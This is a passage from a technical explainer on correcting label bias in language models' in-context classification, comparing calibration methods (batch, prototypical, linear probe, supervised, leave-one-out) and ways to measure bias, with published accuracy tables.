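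The loss of accuracy is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the matching texts are responsible, which doesn't fit their description of the calibrated predictions on QNLI as biased toward entailment. Dividing by a prior that overstates entailment should push predictions away from it. Calibration with content-free inputs also sometimes helps on tasks with two texts. Both methods improved the larger model by 4 to 5 points on QNLI, and the large GPT-3 gained 15 points on CB with four demonstrations. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the type of task alone whether a content-free prior will help or harm. Zhou and colleagues' own method, batch calibration, avoids dummy inputs by estimating the prior from the real inputs.

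## Estimating the bias from unlabelled or labelled examples

A dummy input is useful only if the model treats it as neutral. The alternative is to estimate the bias from texts from the task itself. Some methods use the model's label probabilities over many unlabelled texts, while others fit a correction to a few labelled examples. Each approach has its own assumptions and drawbacks.

### Batch calibration

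Batch calibration, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, uses the model's average prediction over real inputs as the label prior. For one prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the prompt on a batch of $M$ real inputs and record the rescaled label probabilities for each.
2. Average each label's probability over the batch. The averages are the label prior.
3. For each input, divide the probability of each label by that label's average.
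4. Predict the label with the largest quotient.

In symbols,

$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_i, C), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{P(y \mid x_i, C)}{\bar{P}(y \mid C)}$$

Suppose a batch contains four reviews, and the model gives Positive a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Without calibration, all four are Positive. The averages are 0.75 for Positive and 0.25 for Negative, which gives these quotients:

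| Probability of Positive | Quotient for Positive | Quotient for Negative | Calibrated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.40 | Positive |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.80 | Positive |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 1.20 | Negative |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.60 | Negative |

With two labels, the threshold moves from 0.50 to the batch average. Zhou and colleagues describe the correction as a division but write it as a subtraction. They treat the two as equivalent, though they can give different results when there are more than two labels. Averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities also changes the result slightly, and in this example would put the threshold at 0.77. Experimenters should therefore report which version they used.

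The batch can be the test set itself, in which case the method needs no extra model calls. If inputs arrive gradually, the experimenter can keep a running average over small batches. After batch $n+1$, the estimate is

$$\bar{P}_{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1} \bar{P}_n + \frac{1}{n+1} \hat{P}_{n+1}$$

where $\hat{P}_{n+1}$ is the average for the newest batch alone. The threshold then keeps moving while predictions are being made, most of all at the start. Even with a fixed batch, the label of one input depends on the others. The review at 0.7 is Negative in the batch above but would be Positive in a batch with an average of 0.4.

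Zhou and colleagues tested batch calibration on 13 datasets, using PaLM 2 with one demonstration. It raised mean accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger one. On QNLI, where calibrating with "N/A" had greatly reduced the smaller model's accuracy, batch calibration raised accuracy slightly for that model and from 64.7% to 87.9% for the larger one. But the larger model's accuracy fell by about 3 points on both MRPC and QQP, where the task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases.

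### The assumption of balanced classes

In the example with four reviews, batch calibration classifies every review correctly if the two with the highest probabilities are positive and the other two are negative. If all four are positive, the uncalibrated model was right every time and calibration introduces two errors. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the experimenter can't tell from the batch which case applies.

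Batch calibration assumes that the classes are roughly balanced, because the batch average reflects both the model's bias and the actual mix of classes. If a batch is mostly positive, even an unbiased model would give Positive a high average, and dividing by this average would correct for the class mix as if it were bias.

An imbalance does less harm when the probabilities separate the classes well. Suppose 80% of a batch of reviews is positive, and the model gives the positive reviews 0.95 and the negative ones 0.05. The average is 0.77, which falls between the two groups, so no prediction changes. But a positive review with a less decisive probability, such as 0.70, would be misclassified. A batch with only one class is the worst case, because the average must fall among that class's probabilities and some inputs will end up on the wrong side of it.

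If the experimenter knows the class frequencies, they can put them back. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, derive the difference between the true log-odds of a label and the model's log-odds. Part of it depends on the input. The rest, for label $c$ compared with a reference label 0, is

$$\log \frac{P^*(c) \, P(0 \mid C)}{P^*(0) \, P(c \mid C)}$$

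where $P^*$ is the true frequency of each label and $P(\cdot \mid C)$ is the model's label prior. Batch calibration leaves out $P^*$, which is harmless only when all labels are equally frequent. Including it means multiplying each quotient by the label's true frequency. If 80% of reviews are known to be positive, the threshold in the example falls from 0.75 to 0.43, and all four reviews stay Positive.

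A small batch can also be unbalanced by chance. Zhou and colleagues report that about 10 unlabelled inputs were enough for strong performance on PaLM 2-S, but a random batch of 10 from a balanced two-class dataset contains at least seven inputs of the same class about a third of the time. An experimenter who is going to run the test inputs anyway can use a larger batch without extra computation, so there is little reason to use so few.

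### Learning how strongly to correct

Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant for experimenters who have some labelled data. It multiplies the prior by a strength, $\gamma$, before subtracting it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \left[ P(y \mid x, C) - \gamma \bar{P}(y \mid C) \right]$$

A strength of 0 leaves the model uncalibrated, and a strength of 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. For the four reviews, the threshold is $0.50 + 0.25\gamma$, so with a strength of 0.2 it is 0.55 and all four stay Positive. The experimenter tries a range of values, from −5 to 5 in the original experiments, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the labelled set. Choosing the strength this way can compensate for an unbalanced batch, because the experimenter can use the labels to check whether the full correction goes too far.

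With a labelled set that Zhou and colleagues call "128-shot", mean accuracy on PaLM 2-S rose only from 74.3% to 75.3%. Most of the gain came from CB (75.0% to 83.9%) and MRPC (68.6% to 74.3%). Accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points on RTE and on all three parts of ANLI, another entailment dataset.

### Prototypical calibration

Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, use unlabelled texts differently. Instead of averaging the label probabilities, they look for clusters in them. If the model can tell the classes apart, its outputs for positive reviews should gather in one region and its outputs for negative reviews in another, even if both regions are on the Positive side of the usual threshold. The method works as follows:

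1. Run the prompt on a set of unlabelled texts. For each, record the vector of log-probabilities of the $N$ labels.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model with $N$ clusters to these vectors. Each cluster $n$ has a centre $\mu_n$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_n$ that describes its shape, and a mixing weight $\alpha_n$ for its share of the texts.
3. Match the clusters to the labels, one to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from many random starting points and keep the best fit.
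5. Assign each test input to the cluster under which its vector is most likely, and predict that cluster's label.

Step 2 fits the clusters by expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating how likely each text is to belong to each cluster and updating the clusters to match. The result depends on the starting point, so Han and colleagues repeated the fitting 100 times for each task. This takes little time compared with running the language model.

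In step 3, the method chooses the matching with the largest total log-probability. If $k_n$ is the label assigned to cluster $n$, the total is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mu_{n, k_n}$$

Suppose the probability of Positive is 0.9 at the centre of one cluster and 0.6 at the centre of the other. Labelling the first cluster Positive and the second Negative gives a total of $\log 0.9 + \log 0.4$, or about −1.02. The opposite matching gives $\log 0.1 + \log 0.6$, or about −2.81. The first total is higher, so the second cluster is labelled Negative, even though the model gave Positive the higher probability on average for its texts. Step 4 uses the same total to pick the best of the 100 fits.

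Step 5 ignores the mixing weights, because the class proportions in the unlabelled set may differ from those in the test set. In principle this makes prototypical calibration less dependent on balanced classes than batch calibration, because having more texts in one class changes the weights but not the cluster centres. Both classes must still be present, since a mixture with two clusters will split an all-positive set in two and label one part Negative.

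Han and colleagues tested prototypical calibration on nine datasets and five models, from a version of GPT-2 with 0.8 billion parameters to Bloom with 176 billion. It improved accuracy by an average of 13 points over no calibration and 6 points over contextual calibration. With four demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy was 68.0% uncalibrated, 72.9% with contextual calibration and 77.3% with prototypical calibration.

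### When clusters do not match classes

A mixture model with full covariance matrices has 11 parameters to estimate for two labels and 1,679 for 14 labels, compared with 1 and 13 for batch calibration, which estimates only an offset. With too few texts, the clusters can fit random variation in the sample instead of the classes. The fitting uses no labels, so even a stable cluster may reflect a difference between the texts other than their class.

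In *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the published GPT-J results for prototypical calibration, which used 500 to 3,000 unlabelled texts per dataset, with their own runs on far fewer. On DBPedia, which has 14 classes, accuracy with four demonstrations fell from 91.9% with 3,000 texts to 63.8% with 30, well below the uncalibrated model's 82.1%. On SST-2, which has two classes, accuracy fell only from 95.0% with 500 texts to 94.6% with 100.

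Zhou and colleagues found similar instability on PaLM 2, though mostly on tasks with two or three classes. These are some of their accuracy figures with one demonstration:

| Dataset | PaLM 2-S, uncalibrated | PaLM 2-S, prototypical | PaLM 2-S, batch | PaLM 2-L, uncalibrated | PaLM 2-L, prototypical | PaLM 2-L, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 81.20 | 69.82 | 82.45 | 64.68 | 61.01 | 87.90 |
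| CB | 45.71 | 81.07 | 78.21 | 92.86 | 89.29 | 93.21 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.99 | 88.70 | 87.83 | 90.02 | 64.40 | 90.10 |
| QQP | 63.91 | 65.28 | 71.48 | 82.57 | 81.42 | 79.56 |
| Mean of 13 datasets | 66.20 | 67.65 | 74.41 | 75.16 | 76.13 | 81.09 |

Prototypical calibration was sometimes the best method, as on CB with the smaller model. But on BoolQ with the larger model, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 22.4 points across five choices of demonstration, compared with 0.2 for batch calibration. Zhou and colleagues report that prototypical calibration needed more than 500 unlabelled texts before its performance settled.

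The method's average gain in Zhou and colleagues' tests was only 1 to 1.5 points, far below the 13 points in Han and colleagues' original paper. The choice of tasks is a likely reason. Eight of Han and colleagues' nine datasets involve labelling a single text, while most of Zhou and colleagues' involve judging the relation between two texts. The two papers also used different models.

### Linear probe calibration

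Labelled examples make it possible to fit the correction directly. Linear probe calibration, the method Abbas and colleagues propose, transforms the vector of label probabilities $p$ with a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$:

$$\tilde{p} = \text{softmax}(Ap + b)$$

Contextual calibration has the same form, but it sets $A$ from the dummy inputs and $b$ to zero. Here, the experimenter learns both from data:

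1. Set aside some labelled examples that are not in the prompt.
2. Run each through the model with the usual demonstrations in front of it, and record the label probabilities.
3. Start with $A$ and $b$ at zero. Adjust them by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when $\tilde{p}$ gives the correct label a low probability.
4. Apply the fitted $A$ and $b$ to every test input and predict the label with the largest value of $\tilde{p}$.

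With two labels, the corrected log-odds are a linear function, $\alpha p + \beta$, where $p$ is now the probability of Positive. Setting $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = -3$ puts the threshold at $p = 0.75$ and changes a probability of 0.90 to 0.65. Setting $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = -15$ gives the same threshold but changes 0.90 to 0.95. Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ therefore sets both the threshold and how confident the corrected predictions are.

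It can therefore also improve confidence calibration. For GPT-J without demonstrations, it lowered the expected calibration error on all six datasets for which Abbas and colleagues report this error, for example from 0.271 to 0.050 on DBPedia. But it raised the error for Llama 2 13B on RTE, from 0.037 to 0.060.

Mean accuracy on seven datasets was as follows:

| Model and demonstrations | Uncalibrated | Contextual | Linear probe |
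|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 43.1 | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-J, four | 62.8 | 67.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-J, eight | 69.7 | 71.4 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, none | 54.3 | 62.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, four | 74.5 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, eight | 79.4 | 79.9 | 81.2 |

For Llama 2, the gain over no calibration shrank from 15.9 points without demonstrations to 1.8 with eight.

Linear probe calibration uses more labelled examples than an uncalibrated model, so comparing the two directly is not quite fair. Abbas and colleagues therefore gave the other methods the same ten extra examples as demonstrations. With the four original demonstrations, GPT-2 XL scored 66.3% on SST-2. Adding the ten examples to the prompt raised this to 68.9%, or 75.9% with contextual calibration, while using them to fit $A$ and $b$ gave 86.2%. Linear probe calibration also did best on the other two datasets they tested this way.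 This is good evidence that the gain does not come only from having more labels, although the comparison covers just one small model.

Abbas and colleagues mention "as few as five" labelled samples in their abstract, but they used between 30 and 300 per dataset in their main GPT-J experiments. They also searched for the best step size, number of passes and number of examples, and tried different random seeds to find better demonstrations for the fitting prompts. Any labelled data needed for these choices is in addition to the 30 to 300 samples. They list their method's dependence on the demonstrations in the fitting prompts as a limitation, since a poor set can lead to a poor fit.

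Because the examples are labelled, the method can handle unbalanced classes, but the fitted threshold will be off unless the labelled examples have roughly the same class proportions as the test set.

### Reversing a wrong ordering

A shift moves the threshold without changing how the inputs rank. Suppose two positive reviews have log-odds of −1.0 and −0.5 for Positive, and two negative reviews have 0.5 and 1.0. The model separates the classes perfectly but in the wrong direction. Adding a constant to all four scores can get at most two reviews right, by giving every review the same label. Multiplying the scores by −1 classifies all four correctly.

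More generally, if $s(x_1) > s(x_2)$, then $s(x_1) + b > s(x_2) + b$ for every $b$. So when a negative review scores above a positive one, no estimate of the prior can make both predictions right. Multiplying the scores by a negative scale reverses the inequality.

Supervised calibration, the method Gundem and colleagues propose, learns such a scale. It takes the model's log-odds for each label $c$ compared with a reference label, $m_c(x)$, and fits a weight and an offset:

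$$L_c(x) = w_c \, m_c(x) + b_c$$

Fixing every $w_c$ at 1 gives an ordinary shift. A weight between 0 and 1 reduces the influence of the model's evidence, and a negative weight reverses it. The fit is a form of logistic regression with two parameters for each label other than the reference. Linear probe calibration can also reverse an ordering because its $\alpha$ can be negative, but Gundem and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

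The method needs no data beyond the demonstrations. It puts some of them in the prompt, asks the model to classify the rest, and uses their known labels for the fit. With four demonstrations, there are 12 ordered ways to choose two for the prompt. Each leaves two to classify, which gives 24 training examples. But these come from only four distinct texts, so they contain much less information than 24 independent examples would.

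Two constraints limit overfitting. One penalizes corrections that give the same text different probabilities when the demonstrations in the prompt change. The other limits how far the weight and offset can move from their values in the uncalibrated model, depending on how well that model classifies the held-out demonstrations. With two labels, the weight can become negative only if the uncalibrated model classifies fewer than half of the held-out demonstrations correctly. At test time, the method runs the model on each input with several subsets of the demonstrations and averages the corrected probabilities.

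The clearest result is on the five-class SST-5, using Qwen2-7B-Instruct and eight demonstrations:

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 24.3 | 15.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 24.3 | 15.5 |
| Batch calibration | 24.3 | 15.5 |
| Supervised calibration, weights fixed at 1 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Supervised calibration | 43.5 | 41.1 |

The version with fixed weights uses the same data and fitting procedure, so the improvement must come from the weights. Gundem and colleagues attribute it to a reversal, and give an average weight of −0.19 and an offset of −1.29 for "negative" compared with "very negative". These numbers are a weak example of a reversal. They turn log-odds of 2 for "negative" into −1.67, and log-odds of −2 into −0.91. Both corrected values favour "very negative", so for this pair the correction mostly discards the model's evidence. The experiment shows that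 rescaling can help where a shift can't, but not that the model had the whole ordering backwards.

A shift was also enough to do well on SST-5 with the other two models. Contextual calibration reached 50.1% with Llama 2 7B and 54.2% with Mistral 7B, while supervised calibration reached 45.9% and 48.5%. Supervised calibration had much higher macro-F1 with both models, so its correct predictions were spread more evenly over the classes.

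Across all three models and 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations, supervised calibration improved average macro-F1 by 11.1 points over no calibration and 7.1 points over batch calibration. Its accuracy results were less favourable when there were few demonstrations. With four, batch calibration was more accurate on average than supervised calibration for Qwen (74.7% versus 70.6%) and marginally more accurate for Llama, while Mistral was more accurate without calibration (77.0%) than with either method.

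The batch calibration baseline may also not have worked as intended on a two-class hate-speech dataset, which would make its average score too low. With eight demonstrations, its published scores for Qwen imply that every input received the same label, for all five seeds. Batch calibration cannot do this with two labels unless the model gives every input identical probabilities, because the batch average always lies between the highest and lowest values.

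The averaging makes supervised calibration slow. With four demonstrations, classifying 256 inputs took 23 seconds with one subset of each size and 135 seconds with six, compared with about 10.5 seconds for the other methods. With eight demonstrations, the times were 43 and 260 seconds, plus 490 seconds for the fit. The main experiments allowed up to 24 subsets of each size, so they would have taken longer.

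### Choosing a procedure

All of these procedures need label probabilities, so none works with an interface that returns only text, but none needs the model's weights. Each prompt needs its own estimate, so the differences in extra model calls grow with the number of prompts compared. For 20 prompts, contextual calibration adds 60 calls, linear probe calibration with 100 labelled examples adds 2,000, and prototypical calibration with 1,000 separate unlabelled texts adds 20,000. Batch calibration adds none if it uses the test inputs.

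Batch calibration is a reasonable default for a roughly balanced test set. When the classes are unbalanced and labels are available, linear probe calibration is a better choice. Supervised calibration is worth the extra effort mainly when the uncalibrated model does worse than chance or when shifting the decision boundary has not helped.

The paired figures in the table are changes in mean accuracy for PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-L in Zhou and colleagues' experiments on 13 datasets. The other figures come from the papers that proposed each method, which used different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods directly.

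| Procedure | Data beyond the demonstrations | Extra model calls | Reported change in points | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | None | 3 per prompt | −3.8, +2.7 | Single texts with one-token labels | The dummy input favours a label |
| Domain-context calibration | About 50 unlabelled texts | 20 per prompt | −1.2, +1.7 | Bias from the subject matter | Unreliable on pairs of texts |
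| PMI scoring | None | One more score per answer | +24.8 on OpenBookQA, −10.2 on ARC Easy | Answers that change with each question | Penalizes answers that are common phrases |
| Normalized contextual calibration | None | 5 dummy inputs, scored for every label | +9.3 macro-F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Labels with several tokens | Needs the probability of every label token |
| Batch calibration | 10 or more unlabelled inputs, which can be the test set | None | +8.2, +5.9 | Balanced test sets, including pairs of texts | Unbalanced or attacked batches distort the prior |
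| Batch calibration with learned strength | The same, plus a labelled set | One per labelled example | About +1 over batch calibration, PaLM 2-S | Batches that may be unbalanced | Small gain for the labels it needs |
| Prototypical calibration | 500 to 3,000 unlabelled texts | One per text outside the test set | +1.5, +1.0 | Few classes and many unlabelled texts | Clusters that don't match the classes |
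| Linear probe calibration | 30 to 300 labelled examples | One per labelled example | +9.4 for GPT-J and +6.0 for Llama 2 13B, four demonstrations | Unbalanced classes with labels available | Depends on tuning and on the fitting prompts |
| Supervised calibration | None | Several per input, plus the fit | +11.1 macro-F1, three models | Models that order the inputs wrongly | Slow, and fitted to very few distinct texts |

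## Checking whether bias is present and whether calibration removed it

Each calibration procedure relies on assumptions that may not hold for a particular prompt. An experimenter should therefore measure label bias before and after calibrating, using labelled inputs not used to estimate the prior. The checks are simple, but each misses some kinds of failure.

### Predicted shares and recall

The simplest check compares each label's share of the predictions with its true share of the inputs. If half of the reviews are positive and the model labels 78% of all the reviews Positive, it leans toward that label. Small gaps can arise by chance. With 200 inputs, the standard error of a predicted share is up to 3.5 percentage points, so 55% would be compatible with no lean.

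Recall per class, the share of each class's inputs that the model labels correctly, shows which classes the model gets wrong most often. A model that correctly labels 95% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones would label about 78% of the reviews in this example positive. You could not tell from its 67.5% accuracy alone that nearly all its errors are on negative reviews.

F1 can also hide a model's bias toward one class. If a model labels every input as positive on a balanced test set, its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 for that class is 0.67. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) reports an example from anomaly detection in computer logs. Without demonstrations, the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small labelled at least 98.7% of incidents as anomalies on three of four datasets. Its accuracy on those three was 50.0% to 50.7%, but its F1 was 0.67 or higher.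 Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of both classes, so a model that always answered "anomaly" on a balanced test set would score only about 0.33.

### Two measures of label bias

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, propose one measure based on predicted labels and another based on probabilities. The relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy (RSD) measures how unevenly a model performs across classes:

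$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{a} \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} (a_c - a)^2}$$

Here $a_c$ is the recall for class $c$ and $a$ is overall accuracy. The model with recalls of 95% and 40% has an RSD of 0.275/0.675, or 0.41. On a balanced test set, a model that always gives the same label has an RSD of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{L}| - 1}$, which is 1 for two classes and 1.73 for four. RSDs are therefore not directly comparable between tasks with different numbers of labels. Unbalanced test sets also distort the measure. If 80% of reviews are positive, always answering Positive gives an RSD of 0.73, while always answering Negative gives 2.92.

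The other measure, BiasScore, compares the model's average label probabilities with an even split. To keep the mix of classes from affecting the result, it averages within each true class first and then across classes:

$$\bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|X_c|} \sum_{x \in X_c} P(y \mid x, C), \qquad \text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \left| \bar{p}(y) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \right|$$

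$X_c$ is the set of held-out inputs whose correct label is $c$. Reif and Schwartz used 32 held-out inputs per task. With two labels, BiasScore ranges from 0 to 0.5.

Three hypothetical models show what each measure misses on a balanced set of reviews. Model A gives every review a 0.55 probability of being Positive. Model B gives 0.95 to positive reviews and 0.45 to negative ones. Model C gives 0.9 to a random half of each class and 0.1 to the rest.

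| Model | Predicted Positive | Recall, positive / negative | Accuracy | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% / 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 50% | 100% / 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

BiasScore is very low for model A, although the model's predictions are completely one-sided. RSD does not reflect model B's lean toward Positive, which could cause errors on harder reviews. Neither measure shows a problem with model C, so an experimenter must report accuracy alongside both.

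Measuring bias on the same data used to set the correction can also make the correction look more effective than it is. Reif and Schwartz make this point about Fei and colleagues' measure, which uses the same kind of random-word inputs as domain-context calibration. Batch calibration has the same problem, because subtracting a batch's average makes that batch look balanced on average whether or not the correction works on other data.

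### What remains after calibration and fine-tuning

Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to 279 English classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The averages for six of these ten models, with eight demonstrations, were:

| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.077 |
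| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.141 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.088 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.085 |

The instruction-tuned models performed more evenly across classes, but their average probabilities were further from an even split. Reif and Schwartz conclude that tuning makes predictions more confident for some classes than for others. The Llama 2 chat models may also have seen some of these tasks in training, which could make their F1 and RSD better than they would be on unseen tasks.

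Label imbalance among the demonstrations explains little of this bias. On 197 two-class tasks, the bias rose noticeably only when seven or all eight demonstrations had the same label.

The older calibration methods removed less bias than their accuracy gains might suggest. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few or no demonstrations but was largely ineffective for instruction-tuned models given eight or more demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz suspect that these methods work poorly on instruction-tuned models because dummy strings and random words are too unlike the well-formed inputs the models were tuned on.

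They also fine-tuned two of the models on 16 examples per task with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning improved performance and lowered RSD in every setting, but RSD stayed fairly high and BiasScore got worse. A fine-tuned classifier therefore needs the same checks as a prompted one.

Their own method, leave-one-out calibration, estimates the prior from the demonstrations:

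1. Remove one demonstration from the prompt and have the model classify its text using the others.
2. Repeat this for every demonstration and record the label probabilities.
3. Average the probabilities within each true class, then across classes, to get the prior.
4. Divide by this prior, as in contextual calibration.

Removing each demonstration before classifying it keeps the model from copying the answer out of the prompt. Because the method averages by class, it doesn't need balanced data as batch calibration does, but it needs at least one demonstration of each class. It requires only one extra call per demonstration for each prompt. With eight or sixteen demonstrations, it beat both older calibration methods by a wide margin and nearly matched LoRA's performance, with less bias on both measures, though the remaining RSD was still considerable.

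Bias also varied widely with the choice of demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz gave the base Llama 2 7B model five sets of eight demonstrations per task. Choosing the set with the lowest RSD for each task gave an average F1 of 0.55, against 0.47 across all sets. Choosing the set with the lowest BiasScore gave 0.46, no better than choosing arbitrarily. RSD predicts performance better, partly because its formula divides by accuracy.

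### Balanced predictions can still be wrong

Guo and Yuan provide the clearest evidence that balanced predictions can still be inaccurate. They tested the five models from their main experiments with three new pairs of label words (new/old, valid/invalid and moral/immoral) on a balanced set of safe and unsafe statements. Each condition combined one model, one pair and between 4 and 30 demonstrations. In 298 of the 405 conditions, the scores heavily favoured one label. Batch calibration rebalanced all 298, but accuracy reached 70% in only 207.

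In the other 91 conditions, the model divided its predictions between the labels but got more than 30% of them wrong, so correcting the offset was not enough. For example, suppose four reviews, two of them positive, have log-odds for Positive of 3.1, 2.9, 2.4 and 2.2. The model initially labels all four Positive, and subtracting the average of 2.65 leaves two on each side. If the first two are the positive reviews, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. If the first and last are the positive ones, accuracy stays at 50%, even though the predicted shares now match the true ones.

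The 91 failures most likely occurred because the log-odds contained too little information about the input. This is an inference, since Guo and Yuan give that explanation only for nine failures in their main experiments. Some of the 91 may have had useful information but fallen just short of 70%, or the batch average may have been a poor threshold. The 31% failure rate is specific to this experiment, because the 405 conditions come from only 15 combinations of model and label pair, with different numbers of demonstrations.

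An experimenter can separate these cases by checking how well the scores rank the inputs. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive input has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In the example, AUC is 1.0 if the first two reviews are positive and 0.5 if the first and last are. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, so one calculation before calibration shows whether a shift could help:

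- If AUC is near 0.5, the scores barely distinguish the classes, and another prompt or model is a better option than calibration.
- If AUC is high but accuracy is low, the threshold is in the wrong place and calibration should help.
- If AUC is well below 0.5, the model ranks the classes in reverse, which a shift cannot fix.

Calibration may not even restore balance. In Guo and Yuan's main experiments, contextual calibration rebalanced only 16 of 45 one-sided conditions and unbalanced 2 of the 41 that had been balanced. In a test of topic classification with four labels, batch calibration rebalanced 824 of 894 one-sided conditions, while contextual calibration rebalanced 49. Normalized contextual calibration, the method from *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, rebalanced none of the 15 one-sided conditions on which Guo and Yuan tried it.

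A correction that works for one prompt may fail for a similar one. After contextual calibration, one diffusion model answered "new" for 40% of the statements when the prompt had eight demonstrations, but for only 6.5% when it had sixteen. The experimenter should therefore repeat the checks for every prompt.

### Using calibration to test for label bias

Calibration can also help diagnose why predictions are skewed. If the skew comes from a fixed preference for one label, subtracting a good estimate of that preference should remove the skew. Patel and colleagues applied this reasoning to their log-analysis results. They tested two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-14B, on four datasets, each with 150 incidents split evenly between normal and anomalous. They compared prompts with no demonstrations, two fixed demonstrations, and the three labelled incidents most similar to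 the one being classified.

They called a configuration skewed if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of incidents as anomalies. In the models' written answers, six of the eight configurations without demonstrations were skewed, compared with one of the eight with retrieved incidents. To test whether label bias was responsible, Patel and colleagues classified the incidents again from the probabilities of the label words, with and without calibration. The numbers of skewed configurations were:

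| Prompt | Uncalibrated | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three retrieved incidents | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Neither method made much difference overall, and contextual calibration skewed two configurations that had been balanced. Patel and colleagues conclude that correcting a fixed label preference does not reproduce the benefit of retrieval, which gives the model different evidence for each incident.

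That conclusion is sound for the two methods they tested, but it doesn't rule out an offset. Contextual calibration can fail because its dummy inputs estimate the offset poorly, as many of Guo and Yuan's results show. Batch calibration can leave predictions skewed when a few inputs have very different scores from the rest. If 88 of 100 incidents have a probability of about 0.99 and the other 12 have 0.30, the average is 0.91, and 88% of the predictions are still "anomaly". A threshold at the median would split the predictions evenly, but they wouldn't necessarily be correct. A stronger test would also report accuracy after calibration and the AUC.

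### How large the bias is in recent models

Patel and colleagues also ran two other instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The percentages of incidents that these models labelled as anomalies, when the true share was always 50%, were:

| Dataset | Llama, no demonstrations | Llama, retrieved incidents | Claude, no demonstrations | Claude, retrieved incidents |
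|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL (supercomputer) | 91.3 | 60.0 | 92.0 | 56.7 |
| Thunderbird (computer cluster) | 82.0 | 68.0 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| HDFS (file system) | 39.3 | 53.3 | 11.3 | 24.0 |
| OpenStack (cloud) | 16.0 | 40.7 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

Experimenters need to check the share of incidents labelled as anomalies separately for each dataset, because imbalances in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall share. Without demonstrations, Claude labelled 51.8% of incidents across all four datasets as anomalies, even though individual datasets were imbalanced in opposite directions.

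These figures show large imbalances in recent models, but they don't prove label bias in the strict sense. A general preference for "anomaly" would shift predictions in the same direction on all four datasets. The subject matter of the logs may have caused the imbalances, or the models may have misjudged what counts as an anomaly in each system. Each figure also comes from a single run of 150 incidents per dataset.

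Guo and Yuan's results isolate the effect of the label words more clearly. With eight demonstrations in alternating order, the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B gave at least 80% of its answers to one label for 13 of the 18 word pairs with usable output. Qwen3.5-9B, a base model from 2026, did so for 7 of 20. Many of these pairs were deliberately unnatural for the task. When the models sorted news into "world", "sports", "business" and "technology" with at least twelve demonstrations, Llama-3 did not give 70% or more of its answers to one label in any of the 15 conditions, and Qwen3.5 did so in three.

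Chat tuning does not reliably remove the bias. In the same news experiment, with three sets of sensible topic labels, the base version of the diffusion model LLaDA was one-sided in 11 of 45 conditions and the chat-tuned version in 26. Reif and Schwartz, by contrast, found that instruction tuning improved RSD. Given these mixed results, instruction tuning alone is not reason enough to skip the checks. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of their bias remains an open question.

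### Whether more demonstrations are enough

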